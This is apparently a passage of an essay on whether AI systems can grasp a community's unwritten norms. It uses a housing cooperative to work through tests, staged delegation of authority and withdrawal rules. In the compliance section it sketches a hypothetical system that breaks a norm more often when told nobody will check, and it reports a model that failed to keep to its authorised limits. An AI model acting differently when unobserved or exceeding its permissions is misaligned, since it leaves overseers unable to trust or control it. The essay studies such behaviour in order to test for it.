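The laundry-room copy is relational knowledge, since any resident could explain it in a sentence. Knowing when a neighbour can skip the copy without offending anyone is closer to collective knowledge, and this is the kind that Collins thinks machines lack. His argument can be set out in four steps:

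1. Members of a community know more about its norms than they can say.
2. Some of this knowledge is collective, and people acquire it only by taking part in the community's life, above all in its conversations.
3. Language models learn from written text and take no part in that life.
4. The text does not contain enough for them to acquire the knowledge in some other way.

A language model would then be unable to grasp the collective part of a community's norms, however well it reproduces the part people have written down.

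### Which papers physicists ignore

Collins's main evidence comes from physicists who study gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. He sent a small group of them a physics professor's paper attacking the standard method of detecting the waves. One praised the writing and the equations, but they all recognised the paper as fringe science and chose not to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the same few people kept citing one another, and something about the style was wrong. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) say in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that scientists learn what not to read through long face-to-face contact with other experts.

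Residents of the cooperative make similar judgements about noise complaints. They know which neighbours complain every spring and whose complaints deserve a visit. A newcomer who had only the letters might take them all equally seriously.

But Collins surveyed physicists about this paper and tested no models on it, so the case shows how people make the judgement but not that a model would get it wrong. Some of the physicists' reasons also leave written traces that a model could check, such as who cites whom. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources, but they think physicists would be uncomfortable relying on those criteria, because a purely statistical filter would reject every radical new idea. Physicists sometimes consider a wild idea, particularly when they respect the person who proposes it.

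### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne tested models on a variation of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other boxes to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining box. Switching wins the car two times in three. In the variation, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse.

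In April 2025, all 20 models that Collins and Thorne asked advised the contestant to switch boxes. All ten people whose answers they counted considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. A contestant who wants a goat should keep the original box, because it has a two-in-three chance of holding one. One person suggested taking the goat in the open box.

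The contrast is striking but probably overstated. Collins and Thorne had just explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people, so the apocalypse would have stood out as the only new detail. They also discarded four of the 14 replies, two for giving no reasons and two for disputing the original solution. All the models now have newer versions, and Collins and Thorne expected models to get the answer right within a year or two, once people had discussed the puzzle in writing. In their view, that would show only that the text had changed. Later success on the same puzzle therefore can't count against them, and a fair test needs new, unpublished puzzles.

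One result in their own paper fits poorly with this view. In an earlier variation, the boxes had glass doors, so the contestant could see the car, but in 2023 ChatGPT still advised switching. Later versions of ChatGPT got it right. Collins then tried opaque doors and goats that defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled this perfectly, though probably few people had written about that variation. Collins and Thorne admit that they are still puzzled by how ChatGPT did it.

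### What text and talk can teach

A common reply to Collins is that text contains much more than stated rules. Hardly anyone writes down how acceptable it is to belch on a bus, yet in the study by Strimling and colleagues, GPT-4.5 closely estimated how people rate such behavior. This weakens the claim that text contains too little to learn norms from, at least for norms that many people share. The claim remains plausible for a building of 60 households, whose residents settle most things by talking on the stairs and write very little down.

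Accurate predictions by a system without a body also count against the strongest version of Dreyfus's view, that only a creature with a body like ours could know what our norms require. They don't refute the weaker view that a body helps. Collins rejected the strong version long before language models existed. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) recounts his dispute with Dreyfus over Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been almost totally disabled from birth but, according to Sacks, spoke fluently about a world she could barely act in. Collins concluded that a person can come to understand a practice through conversation alone. He and Evans call this interactional expertise, and a sports coach who has never played the sport may have it.

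This theory makes it harder for Collins to dismiss language models, which have absorbed more language than any person could. He answers that learning from the internet isn't socialisation. Children first learn from their families what counts as true, clean or kind, and then join more specialised groups. A language model takes in text from all these groups without belonging to any of them, and its developers correct its values afterwards. Collins concedes that modern systems come much closer to human socialisation than older ones did, and that future systems able to understand speech and recognise objects might acquire an equivalent of a child's early learning. Collins and Thorne also imagine placing a model in a community of physicists to learn from their conversations, but think it would still lack the general training in physics that comes first.

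Collins's argument is about how developers train models now, and it leaves open whether a machine could ever grasp collective knowledge. A community could give a system transcripts of its meetings, which would supply some of the conversation missing from its training. The community probably couldn't record casual conversations on the stairs, and most residents would not want it to.

Others, such as Budding in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), think that language models can already have tacit knowledge. Budding uses a definition by the philosopher Martin Davies, on which a system tacitly knows a rule if something inside it represents the rule and causes the behaviour that the rule covers. Suppose that two systems answer 40 questions about the laundry room correctly. One has stored 40 separate answers. The other uses a single internal state to produce all of them, so changing that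 state would change all 40 answers together. Only the second tacitly knows the rule in Davies's sense. Davies himself denied that neural networks, which include language models, could meet his conditions.

Budding and Collins are partly talking about different things. A model could have the internal structure Davies describes, but for a rule the community abandoned last year. Collins would say that the model lacks the community's knowledge because it took no part in the conversations that changed the rule.

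### People as completers of patterns

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) models people as pattern completers. In its theory, each person has something like a language model in the brain and acts by predicting what someone like them would do next. The paper therefore rejects the contrast critics often draw between language models, which they say only continue patterns, and people, who they say understand what they are doing.

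Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana on the table. In Leibo and colleagues' theory, the sight enters a global workspace, which holds whatever bears on her present decision. Her memory adds that she is hungry and likes apples. Her brain then behaves as if it were answering three questions from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this? The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple, or the banana if she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him. She never calculates a reward. Once she has recalled the same information often enough, her predictive network absorbs it, and it affects what she does without being recalled.

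The theory uses this difference to separate two kinds of norm. An explicit norm is one that people can state in standard words the whole community shares, such as a law or a proverb. It works by entering the workspace, where it changes what seems likely to come next. An implicit norm has no agreed wording, and works because the network has already absorbed it. For example, most people know when someone is standing too close in conversation, but they would give different answers if asked for the correct distance. The two kinds can conflict, as when the posted speed limit is 65 miles an hour but other drivers expect everyone to do 75.

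Most of the cooperative's unwritten norms would still be explicit, in the sense that residents could state them if asked. A community can tell an AI system about these. Others, such as how long someone can press a neighbour before it becomes rude, are probably implicit. A system that had only a list of rules would be like someone who has heard the rules of a card game but never played it.

Leibo and colleagues conjecture that a newcomer to a population will adopt its norms after seeing what others approve and disapprove of. They assume that the newcomer can tell which actions express disapproval, and that its predictive network is similar enough to everyone else's. People don't always meet these conditions. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, while living with an Inuit group in northern Canada, misunderstood repeated warnings about showing emotion in public, and her hosts had to use stronger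 and stronger sanctions. In Wynn and colleagues' debates, the newcomer received only silence and mostly failed in a similar way.

The theory also limits the word "norm" to patterns that hold among large numbers of people who don't know one another. Among people who know one another, what is appropriate depends on their history together. A cooperative of 60 households falls between the two, so the conjecture about newcomers may only partly apply to it.

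If the theory is right, people also continue patterns, so doing this is no reason in itself to deny that a system understands. A particular model may still not have learned the right patterns. Leibo and colleagues offer the theory as a useful way of modelling people, not as a description of what people really are, so it can't prove that models and people understand norms in the same way.

### Why past agreement cannot settle the next case

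Ludwig Wittgenstein described a deeper difficulty in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000. Then he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit the rule "add 2", but they also fit the rule "add 2 up to 1,000, and 4 after that".

Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Everything she has done so far fits addition, but it also fits an invented operation that Kripke calls "quus":

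x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are below 57; otherwise 5

Suppose a woman is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. Kripke asks what fact about her past shows that by "+" she meant addition rather than quus, a function for which the correct answer here is 5. Her past answers can't show it, because they fit both functions. Any instructions she gave herself can't show it either, because their words could be interpreted in more than one way.

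The same problem arises in the cooperative. Suppose a system has agreed with residents in 40 cases where a household had recently used the repair fund, and every repair cost less than $5,000. The system may have learned that recent users let others go first, or that they do so only for repairs below $5,000. A $6,000 case would distinguish these rules, but it would not rule out a change at $10,000. If ten kinds of case remain untested, and each has two possible answers, then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different rules agree with everything the system has done so far.

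Logically, this applies to people just as much. A resident who has followed the norm for ten years might also turn out to have meant something else by it. Her neighbours trust her because people with similar bodies and upbringings usually extend a rule in similar ways, and because they have seen her do so in many other matters. There is less evidence of this kind about AI systems, and some of it is discouraging, such as the over-imitation in Wynn and colleagues' debates. But models learn from human writing, so they pick up many of the ways people extend rules. A tester can also give a model thousands of new cases, far more than any resident would tolerate.

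Kripke's answer, which he presents as Wittgenstein's, is that no fact about a person taken alone settles which rule she follows. People say she is adding when her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct her when her answers differ. Many scholars doubt that Wittgenstein believed this, and other philosophers have proposed different solutions. But Collins and Evans start from a similar reading, in which members of a group get their understanding from its shared language and practice.

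This answer has some appeal for norms. When the cooperative receives its first application for solar panels, there may be no correct way to extend the queueing norm until residents have argued about it, so a system that predicts the outcome badly may not have misunderstood anything. If the system has a vote, it also helps decide what the norm will be. Collins warns that AI systems may end up socialising people to agree with them, when people should be socialising the systems. Residents who got used to the system's answer on solar panels might come to think of it as their own.

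### The Imitation Game

Collins and Evans use the Imitation Game to test whether someone has picked up a group's tacit knowledge. A judge from the group questions two hidden people, one a member and the other an outsider pretending to be one, and tries to tell which is which. Alan Turing had proposed a similar game for machines. *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods* (2015) presents Collins and Evans's version as a combination of experiment and survey, since researchers can compare how often different groups pass and study what the judges asked.

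The game works because it is hard to pretend to belong to a group with a shared understanding when a member of that group is asking the questions. Anyone can claim to have brown hair, Collins points out, because people with brown hair share no special understanding.

*Quantifying the Tacit* lists trials involving colour-blind people, blind people and people with perfect pitch, as well as trials on relations between men and women. Collins and Evans's theory predicts that blind people should be able to pass as sighted in conversation, because they have spent their lives among sighted people who talk about what they see. Collins and Evans did not really expect this to hold in such a hard case and ran the trials to find out where the theory failed, but to their surprise they found no such point. They have since suggested that some conditions present from birth may affect early brain development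 enough to require a change to the theory. In their more recent games between men and women, judges of both sexes identified the pretender more often than chance, so living alongside a group for a lifetime doesn't guarantee that someone can pass as a member.

After nearly a decade among gravitational-wave physicists, Collins passed as one of them, and Collins, Grote and colleagues report that he has now passed twice. In the test that he and Evans describe, the organisers made allowances for him. They banned mathematical questions, avoided personal ones such as who had supervised his doctorate, edited the answers to remove obvious stylistic clues, and told the judges to concentrate on substance.

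Collins showed more clearly what he had learned in a 2000 argument with Barry Barish, who directed a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said a 40-metre prototype had already reduced unwanted noise far enough, so the full-sized detectors only needed their extra length. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique the larger detectors would need. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that the technique could add noise of its own, though he considered this a routine technical matter. Collins had come up with a relevant objection during a conversation, which is harder than recalling an answer.

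Collins and Evans don't treat passing as a requirement for interactional expertise. A single game is messy, and most of their results compare groups, so they reveal little about individuals.

### Playing the game with an AI system

The cooperative could play the game with an AI system as the hidden outsider. One resident, the judge, would type questions, and another resident and the system would each reply. A helper would retype the answers in a similar style and send them after the same delay, because the judge could otherwise identify the system by its speed and polish. The questions should be about invented neighbours, since in a building of 60 households the judge might recognise a real resident from a single anecdote.

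The tester should also run games in which the outsider is a person from another building who has read the same records as the system. If judges can't identify that person either, the questions are too easy or the cooperative's norms are much like everyone else's. Suppose each outsider plays 20 games with different judges, who may say they are unsure. The outsider's score is the number of right guesses minus wrong guesses, divided by 20, so an outsider nobody can detect should score about 0.

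| Hidden outsider | Right guesses | Wrong guesses | Unsure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person from another building | 16 | 2 | 2 | 0.70 |
| AI system | 11 | 6 | 3 | 0.25 |

Judges who were guessing would typically produce a score about 0.2 above or below zero. The system's score could therefore be due to chance, while the other outsider's almost certainly isn't. But 20 games are too few to show that judges can't detect the system, because its true score could plausibly be as high as 0.6.

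Judges should also explain each guess, because they may identify the system for reasons unrelated to its grasp of the norms, such as answers that are too tidy. A judge who notices that it would complain to the general meeting before speaking to the neighbour has found a gap in its understanding. A system can also escape notice by being vague. Judges can make this harder by asking respondents what they would do in an awkward situation, then following up as Collins did with Barish.

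Even a clear pass in the game shows only that someone can talk like a member, and Collins and Evans distinguish understanding a practice from being able to carry it out. Because a convincing performance is enough to pass, a developer who trained a system to win might produce one that sounds like a neighbour but still decides badly.

### Whether understanding matters for delegation

One view is that a community needs only reliable behaviour. The cooperative lets its treasurer sign payments based on what she has done, without examining her inner life, and replaces her if she does the job badly. Jarrett and colleagues similarly judged their digital representatives by outcomes. Whether the cooperative could hold an AI system to account as it does its treasurer is a separate question.

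The opposing view is that understanding keeps behaviour reliable when circumstances change. Collins and Thorne argue that new problems will always arise before anyone has written about them, and that models fail on these problems. If so, success on familiar cases would be a poor guide to how a model will handle the cases that matter most.

The two views lead to much the same test. If a lack of understanding makes a system unreliable in new circumstances, its failures should appear when a tester changes the circumstances. Suppose the cooperative permanently closes its laundry room. Residents may want applicants to pin their forms by the front door instead, or may be relieved to drop the custom. The tester can ask residents privately, before they have discussed it, and then ask the system. If the system still sends applicants to the laundry room, it has learned where the form goes but not why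 residents care. If it matches the residents' answers on many new, unpublished changes of this kind, the community has good reason to rely on it in similar situations, even if Collins would still say that it doesn't understand.

The disagreement matters most for changes that nobody has thought to test. People who care only about behaviour have none to examine in those cases, so they must assume the system will carry on as before. Those who think understanding matters would examine what produces the system's answers, for instance by checking whether one internal state lies behind all its judgements about the repair fund. This could reveal that a system had merely memorised its answers, but it couldn't guarantee the next answer, because Kripke's problem applies to internal states as well as past behaviour, and it applies to the residents too.

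## Deciding how much authority to delegate, and checking it afterwards

Test scores alone can't determine how much authority a community should give an AI system. A system that predicts 60% of close votes might be a useful adviser, because members can ignore bad advice, but it would be a poor choice for making irreversible decisions. The housing cooperative can therefore extend a system's authority in stages, asking for stronger evidence as mistakes become more serious and harder to undo.

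### Four stages of authority

In a silent trial, the system and the committee each decide every application to the repair fund, and an outsider keeps the system's answers sealed. An advisory system shows the committee its recommendation. With an overturnable vote, the system's decision takes effect unless a household objects. A binding vote is final, but only for cases within limits the cooperative has set.

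| Stage | Tests to pass first | What a mistake costs | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Ratings of everyday conduct; learning a norm from a record | The tester's time | Nobody needs to |
| Advice | Vignettes about the cooperative's own norms; the test for over-imitation; sealed decisions about as accurate as members' predictions | A bad award, if the committee follows the advice | The committee, before it decides |
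| Overturnable vote | Paired cases; questions about whom to consult; blind judging of reasons; a test of compliance | An offended household, and the effort of objecting | Any household, within 14 days |
| Binding vote within limits | Proposals that nobody dared to make; a year of overturnable votes; confidence that matches accuracy | Money already spent, and a grievance with no appeal | A general meeting, but only for future cases |

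A silent trial lets the system make its early mistakes without offending anyone. Some norms are hard to learn except by breaking them. If the outsider tells the system afterwards how residents would have reacted, it can learn from breaches that never took effect. The tester then needs fresh cases to measure what it has learned. A year's trial will include too few close cases to judge the system on, so the tester has to rely mostly on invented ones.

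Advice is harder to evaluate because it influences the decisions that the tester compares it with. If the committee starts agreeing with the system more often, the system may have improved, or the committee may have stopped thinking for itself. To find out which, the tester can withhold the advice in a random fifth of cases until the committee has decided. At first, the cooperative should also not let the system advise on warnings or penalties, since the models Rai and colleagues tested predicted punishment where people expected none.

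The power to overturn the system's vote is useful only if members are willing to use it. A household that challenges the system's award still has to confront a neighbour, because residents expect anyone who objects to speak to the applicant first. A year without objections could therefore mean that residents are content or that they are too embarrassed to object. It would help if one private request to the outsider sent a case back to the committee.

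For binding votes, software can enforce some of the limits. *Toward Web 4.0* describes a permission check that allows or denies each action based on who requests it and the current state of the accounts, so it can apply a spending cap or an expiry date. The cooperative might let the system award up to $500 at a time and $5,000 in total, with the permission expiring on 31 December. But such tools are immature. Only two of the 13 technical standards the survey found for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain were final. A cap also limits only the money at stake, and a $50 award to a household that should have waited its turn can offend people as much as a large one.

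Whether the system has a vote or a veto matters too. With one vote on a committee of five, it changes the outcome only when the other four split evenly. With a veto, it can block any application. Suppose the committee would approve 184 of 200 applications and the system wrongly objects to 5% of those 184. A veto would then block about nine good applications, so it requires a much lower rate of false alarms than a vote.

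### When the system should refer a case to members

A system with a vote can refer cases it is unsure about to the committee, and the cooperative can calculate how sure the system should be before it decides a case alone.

Let p be the probability that the system's decision fits the residents' norms. If it decides alone and is wrong, it offends a norm, at a cost of C. If it refers a case that it would have decided correctly, the referral was needless, at a cost of R. The expected losses are:

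Deciding alone: (1 − p) × C

Referring: p × R

Referring is better when p × R is smaller than (1 − p) × C, which means that the system should refer the case if:

p < C ÷ (C + R)

Suppose a referral takes three committee members 20 minutes each, or one hour in total, and putting two applications in the wrong order takes up 19 hours of residents' time in visits, apologies and meetings. The system should then refer any case about which it is less than 95% sure (19 ÷ 20). This calculation counts the committee's hour only when the system would have been right. Counting it for every referral lowers the cut-off slightly, to 94.7% (1 − 1 ÷ 19).

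| Kind of case | Cost of offending (hours) | Cost of needless referral (hours) | Refer if less sure than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to query a form that nobody pinned up | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Order of two applications | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| A flat without heating | 199 | 1 | 99.5% |
| Order of two applications, if only a general meeting can hear referrals | 19 | 30 | 39% |

The last row shows why referrals need to take up little of the households' time. If all 60 households must spend half an hour on each one, the cut-off falls to 39%. A system that chooses the likelier answer to a yes-or-no question is always at least 50% sure, so it would never refer one.

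Over a year, suppose the system is 99% sure of 30 applications, 90% sure of six and 60% sure of four, all of them about the order of two applications. The cooperative can compare three policies:

| Policy | Expected loss from offences (hours) | Expected loss from needless referrals (hours) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide all 40 | 47.5 | 0 | 47.5 |
| Refer all 40 | 0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Refer the ten below 95% | 5.7 | 7.8 | 13.5 |

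Letting the system decide everything is worse than giving it no authority. Using the cut-off saves about 24 hours a year, but testing the system takes 60 hours if each of the 60 households spends an hour a year on private ballots. On these figures, a binding vote isn't worthwhile for the cooperative, though it might be for a forum whose moderators handle thousands of posts a week.

This assumes that the system is right as often as its confidence implies. If it were right in only 85% of the 30 cases where it claimed to be 99% sure, the expected harm from offences in those cases, measured in hours, would rise from 5.7 to 85.5. The tester can check by counting errors among the cases where the system is confident. If it makes none in 59 such cases, she can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, as the heating cases require,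 would take 598 cases without an error. The cooperative will never have that many, so the system should always refer heating cases. Measuring their harm in hours is artificial anyway, because residents refuse to trade away their commitment to keeping every household warm.

### An AI member on a fund's board

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, has already given an AI system a vote. Its *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) as a "digital independent member" of its board. According to Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025), SKAI can vote on the fund's strategic and financial decisions. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a draft listing document for the national railway company, describes SKAI more cautiously, as an additional member that the government appointed "on a pilot basis".

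SKAI uses a Kazakh language model called Alem LLM and analyses regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other fund records. It is unclear from the announcement whether developers trained the model on these records or only let it search them. This would matter in a backtest, because a system that can look up a past decision doesn't have to predict it.

Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* says that SKAI was elected on 26 September 2025 and records that it attended six of the seven board meetings held in the rest of the year. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, a notice from the prime minister's office, confirms that SKAI had voting rights at its first meeting. In BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), a Kazakh news report, fund official Ablaikhan Ospanov said in January that each meeting considers three to seven questions,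 and that SKAI gives an opinion on each and then votes. He said that SKAI, like the other members, had voted in favour on almost all of them.

That record is no evidence that SKAI understands the board. Six meetings with three to seven questions each amount to 18 to 42 votes, and always voting in favour would have matched the other members almost every time. Neither the announcement nor Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* mentions any test of whether SKAI knows the board's unwritten norms, such as whom to consult before putting a proposal to a vote. The fund nevertheless plans to extend its other AI assistants to the companies it owns, and aims for AI support in up to 70% of decisions within two years.

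The legal basis for SKAI's seat is in dispute. The Russian news agency TASS reports, in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* (2026), that an association of minority shareholders published a reply from Kazakhstan's financial regulator. The regulator wrote that only a natural person can be a director of a joint-stock company, whoever owns the shares. It added that an independent director must exercise professional judgement and bear both personal responsibility and a fiduciary duty to act in the company's interests.

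The fund still lists SKAI as a director. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members, including someone who joined in April 2026. KASE, the country's stock exchange, reports in *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) that the board "consists of eight people", which matches the fund's list only if SKAI is counted.

The word "independent" is also doubtful. The fund lists four independent directors, all of them human. The government owns the fund, one of its ministries owns the model behind SKAI, and the computer that runs it belongs to Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio. Under the fund's rules, directors may not vote on matters where they have a conflict of interest. The fund would need to decide how that rule applies to SKAI when the board votes on Kazakhtelecom.

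### Knowing a norm and keeping it

A system can identify exactly what residents expect and still do something else. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell therefore ask for normative compliance as well as normative competence. A compliant system follows the community's norms even when nobody is likely to punish a breach. Competence without compliance may make matters worse, since a system that predicts sanctions well can also predict which breaches will go unnoticed.

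One proposed measure of compliance is "sanction regret". It counts how many more punishable acts a system commits than an agent that knows and follows the community's norms would, giving later acts less weight. Acts count whether or not anyone punishes them, so a system that never gets caught could still have a high score.

The cooperative could test this by giving the system a goal that conflicts with a norm. For example, the system might have to finish scheduling repairs by Friday, when the quickest way is to skip asking the household whose wall the plumber will open. The tester prepares 40 such cases. In half of them she tells the system that the committee will read the log, and in the other half that nobody will. She also asks the system, separately, what residents would expect.

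Suppose the system describes the norm correctly every time, but skips the household in one of the 20 cases with a reader and in seven of the 20 without. Its knowledge is perfect, but its sanction regret is 8 if a compliant agent would never skip anyone. A gap this large would arise by chance about four times in 100, so the system probably behaves better when it expects somebody to check.

Developers have met a related problem in practice. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

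A community can use permissions to enforce limits that software can check. For example, a system that cannot release payments cannot overspend. But no permission setting can make a system ask a neighbour politely before it schedules work behind her kitchen wall. People break norms too, so it is reasonable to compare the system with the current treasurer. However, residents have known the treasurer for years, and a system may behave differently if a situation looks like a test. The tester should therefore also check a random sample of the system's real decisions without announcing which ones.

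### How a system can change the norms it applies

Even a system that applies every norm correctly today will become outdated if the residents change their minds. The risk is greater if it keeps learning from the cooperative's decisions, because more and more of those decisions will be its own. If it decides 30 of 40 applications a year, after three years it will have produced 90 of the latest 120 precedents. Its own decisions might then keep confirming a norm that most residents have dropped. The cooperative should label the system's decisions and leave them out of both the system's training material and the answer key.

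A system also changes norms by enforcing them more or less often than people did. Suppose the repair committee used to query four out of five forms that nobody had pinned up in the laundry room, and the system now handles three quarters of all forms. If the system ignores the custom, an applicant who skips it has only a 20% chance of being queried, and the custom will probably die out. If the system queries every such form, the chance is 95%, and a custom that people enforced with some tolerance becomes a strict rule. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell worry that weaker enforcement could undermine the law too. If AI agents replace human business partners but don't refuse to deal with people who break the law, people will have less reason to obey it.

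The tester can measure the system's influence on opinion, though only roughly in a small community. They can describe a new kind of case to all 60 households and show a random half the system's recommendation before asking all of them for their views. With 30 households in each half, a difference between the halves smaller than about 25 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The same test in a large forum could detect much smaller effects.

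The system's influence on norms isn't always a reason to object. New members, new committees and new machines have always changed how people live together, and the laundry room custom may not be worth keeping. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell point out that legislatures and courts can change the rules without disorder, as when governments began to require seat belts. In that case, people can identify who made the change and vote them out. When a norm fades because of how a developer set up the software, no resident has decided to drop it. The cooperative could require the system to report any pattern of queries that differs from the committee's past practice, and let residents vote on the change.

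### Whether a member nobody can punish may decide

Some people would refuse an AI system a vote even if it predicted perfectly what the community wants. A resident who votes badly has to live with the result, and she may also have to face her neighbours, lose her seat on the committee or pay for the damage. On this view, she is entitled to decide for the others partly because she is answerable to them, and a system that faces no such consequences is not entitled to decide for them.

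The objection fits how scholars describe accountability. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reports a common account with three phases: someone gives information about what they did, answers questions and defends it, and then faces a judgement that may include sanctions. In ancient Athens, elected officials had to justify their conduct to the assembly and win a vote of confidence ten times a year, and those who failed could face trial, exile or death. An AI system can supply information and answer questions, but its stated reasons may not be its real ones, and exile would mean nothing to it.

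Cranefield and Oren think software agents could still take part in accountability. They argue that its broader purpose is to encourage learning, trust and better conduct, and that a rational agent which expects sanctions for poor work will put more effort into the goals it must answer for. The argument holds only if the agent has goals a sanction can frustrate. Developers could build some equivalent into a system, but residents would struggle to check that it worked.

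Their survey of the literature may contain a better reply. It lists four remedies that the public expects when a service fails: putting the error right, compensating those it harmed, making sure it doesn't happen again, and sanctioning those responsible. If the system wrongly refuses a household's application, the cooperative can provide the first three without the system having to suffer, by paying for the repair, compensating the household for the delay and changing the system's instructions.

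An offended neighbour will still want somebody to answer for the decision and face the sanction. *Beyond data*, an opinion essay on culture and AI, ties legitimacy to people taking responsibility in this way. It argues that a model may identify which historic buildings are most at risk, but that choosing which to save requires judgement and public legitimacy. The essay doesn't show that a model would choose badly. But legitimacy is separate from accuracy, so a high test score can't provide it.

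The cooperative could meet much of the objection by naming a resident who adopts each of the system's votes as her own and answers for it at the general meeting. She would need enough time to read the cases and the power to stop the system, or she would take the blame for decisions she didn't control. This works for advice and votes that can be overturned, but less well for binding votes, whose whole appeal is that nobody has to look at each case. Residents who think that only a neighbour may settle such matters have a reason to stop at the earlier stages, and the cooperative should vote on that question before anyone knows the test scores.

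### Institutions that an AI system could consult

Even a competent and compliant system will meet cases that no norm clearly covers. People facing such cases ask around, consult a lawyer or wait for a court to rule. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose similar bodies for AI systems, which they call Model Specification Institutions.

A community would first choose members for such a body by its own procedures, much as the law governs the selection of juries. They might form a citizens' assembly, an expert panel or an online jury. They would write a document setting out what the community expects of AI systems, and produce examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct that developers could use in training. For cases that arise later, a system could ask the body for a ruling, either from a human jury or from a model that predicts what the jury would decide.

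Their example is an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large shop. A local politician sends a message urging the shop to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. If the retailers' trade association has ruled that agents should ignore political pressure, the agent can probably work out the answer from the document. But if the politician complains that the supplier treats its workers unfairly, the agent needs to know whether a court has established this and whether the labour rules are in dispute, so it may have to ask a jury.

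Such an institution would be useful only if residents accepted its rulings and adjusted their own disapproval to match, because on the Hadfield–Weingast model, labels of right and wrong matter only if ordinary members act on them. The rulings would need to be clear, general, neutral and fairly stable, and developers could have no say in choosing the institution's members. The AI systems would also have to recognise when to send it a question, which may be the hardest condition to meet because a system that is confidently wrong will not send one.

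Predicted rulings also need regular checking. Suppose a large forum sends 1,000 questions a month to a model that predicts the jury's rulings, and the jury also hears 50 of them, chosen at random. If the jury agrees with 46 of the 50 predictions, the agreement rate is 92%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%. A forum that needs 95% accuracy would have to let the jury hear more cases.

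For the cooperative, a panel of five residents drawn by lot could do the same job, and it would provide the low-effort referrals that the expected-loss calculation requires. But its rulings would turn unwritten norms into written ones. Residents now speak to an applicant before objecting because they think it decent. Once a panel has ruled that they must, some may do it as a formality, and others may look for exceptions. Like all written rules, the rulings will also have gaps. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell offer the idea as a research programme rather than a finished design, so a community that tried it would be running an experiment.

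### Retesting and withdrawing authority

Passing the tests once isn't enough, because the residents, the building and the system all change. The cooperative could follow a schedule like this:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every month | The committee decides one of the system's cases without seeing its answer, and the outsider compares the two. |
| Every six months | Residents privately rate 20 fixed vignettes, and the system predicts the ratings again. |
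| Every year | The tester repeats all the tests for the current stage with new cases. The system's authority then lapses unless a general meeting renews it. |
| After a change of model, instructions or bylaws, or once ten households have moved | The system returns to a silent trial until it has passed the tests again. |

The fixed vignettes show whether the residents' views have changed, and the new cases show whether the system can handle situations it hasn't seen. The outsider should keep the ratings away from the system, which could otherwise memorise them. A new model needs testing even when its developer calls it an improvement. GPT-5.4, for example, did slightly worse than the older GPT-5 in the 90-society study.

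The cooperative should also agree in advance on when to withdraw the system's authority, since people who have come to rely on it will be tempted to excuse its mistakes. Some events should lead to immediate suspension, including any action outside its permissions, any attempt to hide one, and any decision to leave a household without heat. The cooperative should keep a count of other errors. If the system is right 99% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, it should make two or more errors in 30 such cases less than 4% of the time, so a second error within those 30 is a good reason to return it to giving advice.

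Residents' behaviour may reveal problems earlier than the error count does. Several changes deserve attention:

- Applicants start attaching photographs or choosing words that they think the system likes.
- The committee approves every recommendation, including some that the tester has deliberately made bad.
- Private ballots show growing disagreement with the system's decisions, but nobody objects to them openly.
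- The resident who answers for its votes can no longer explain them, or resigns and nobody will replace her.

A committee can realistically withdraw authority from an AI system only if its members can take the work back. If they haven't decided an application for three years, they may have lost the habit of asking the plumber, and newer members may never have learned why people pin forms up in the laundry room. The committee should keep deciding about a quarter of the applications itself, including some easy ones, and newer members should take their turn.
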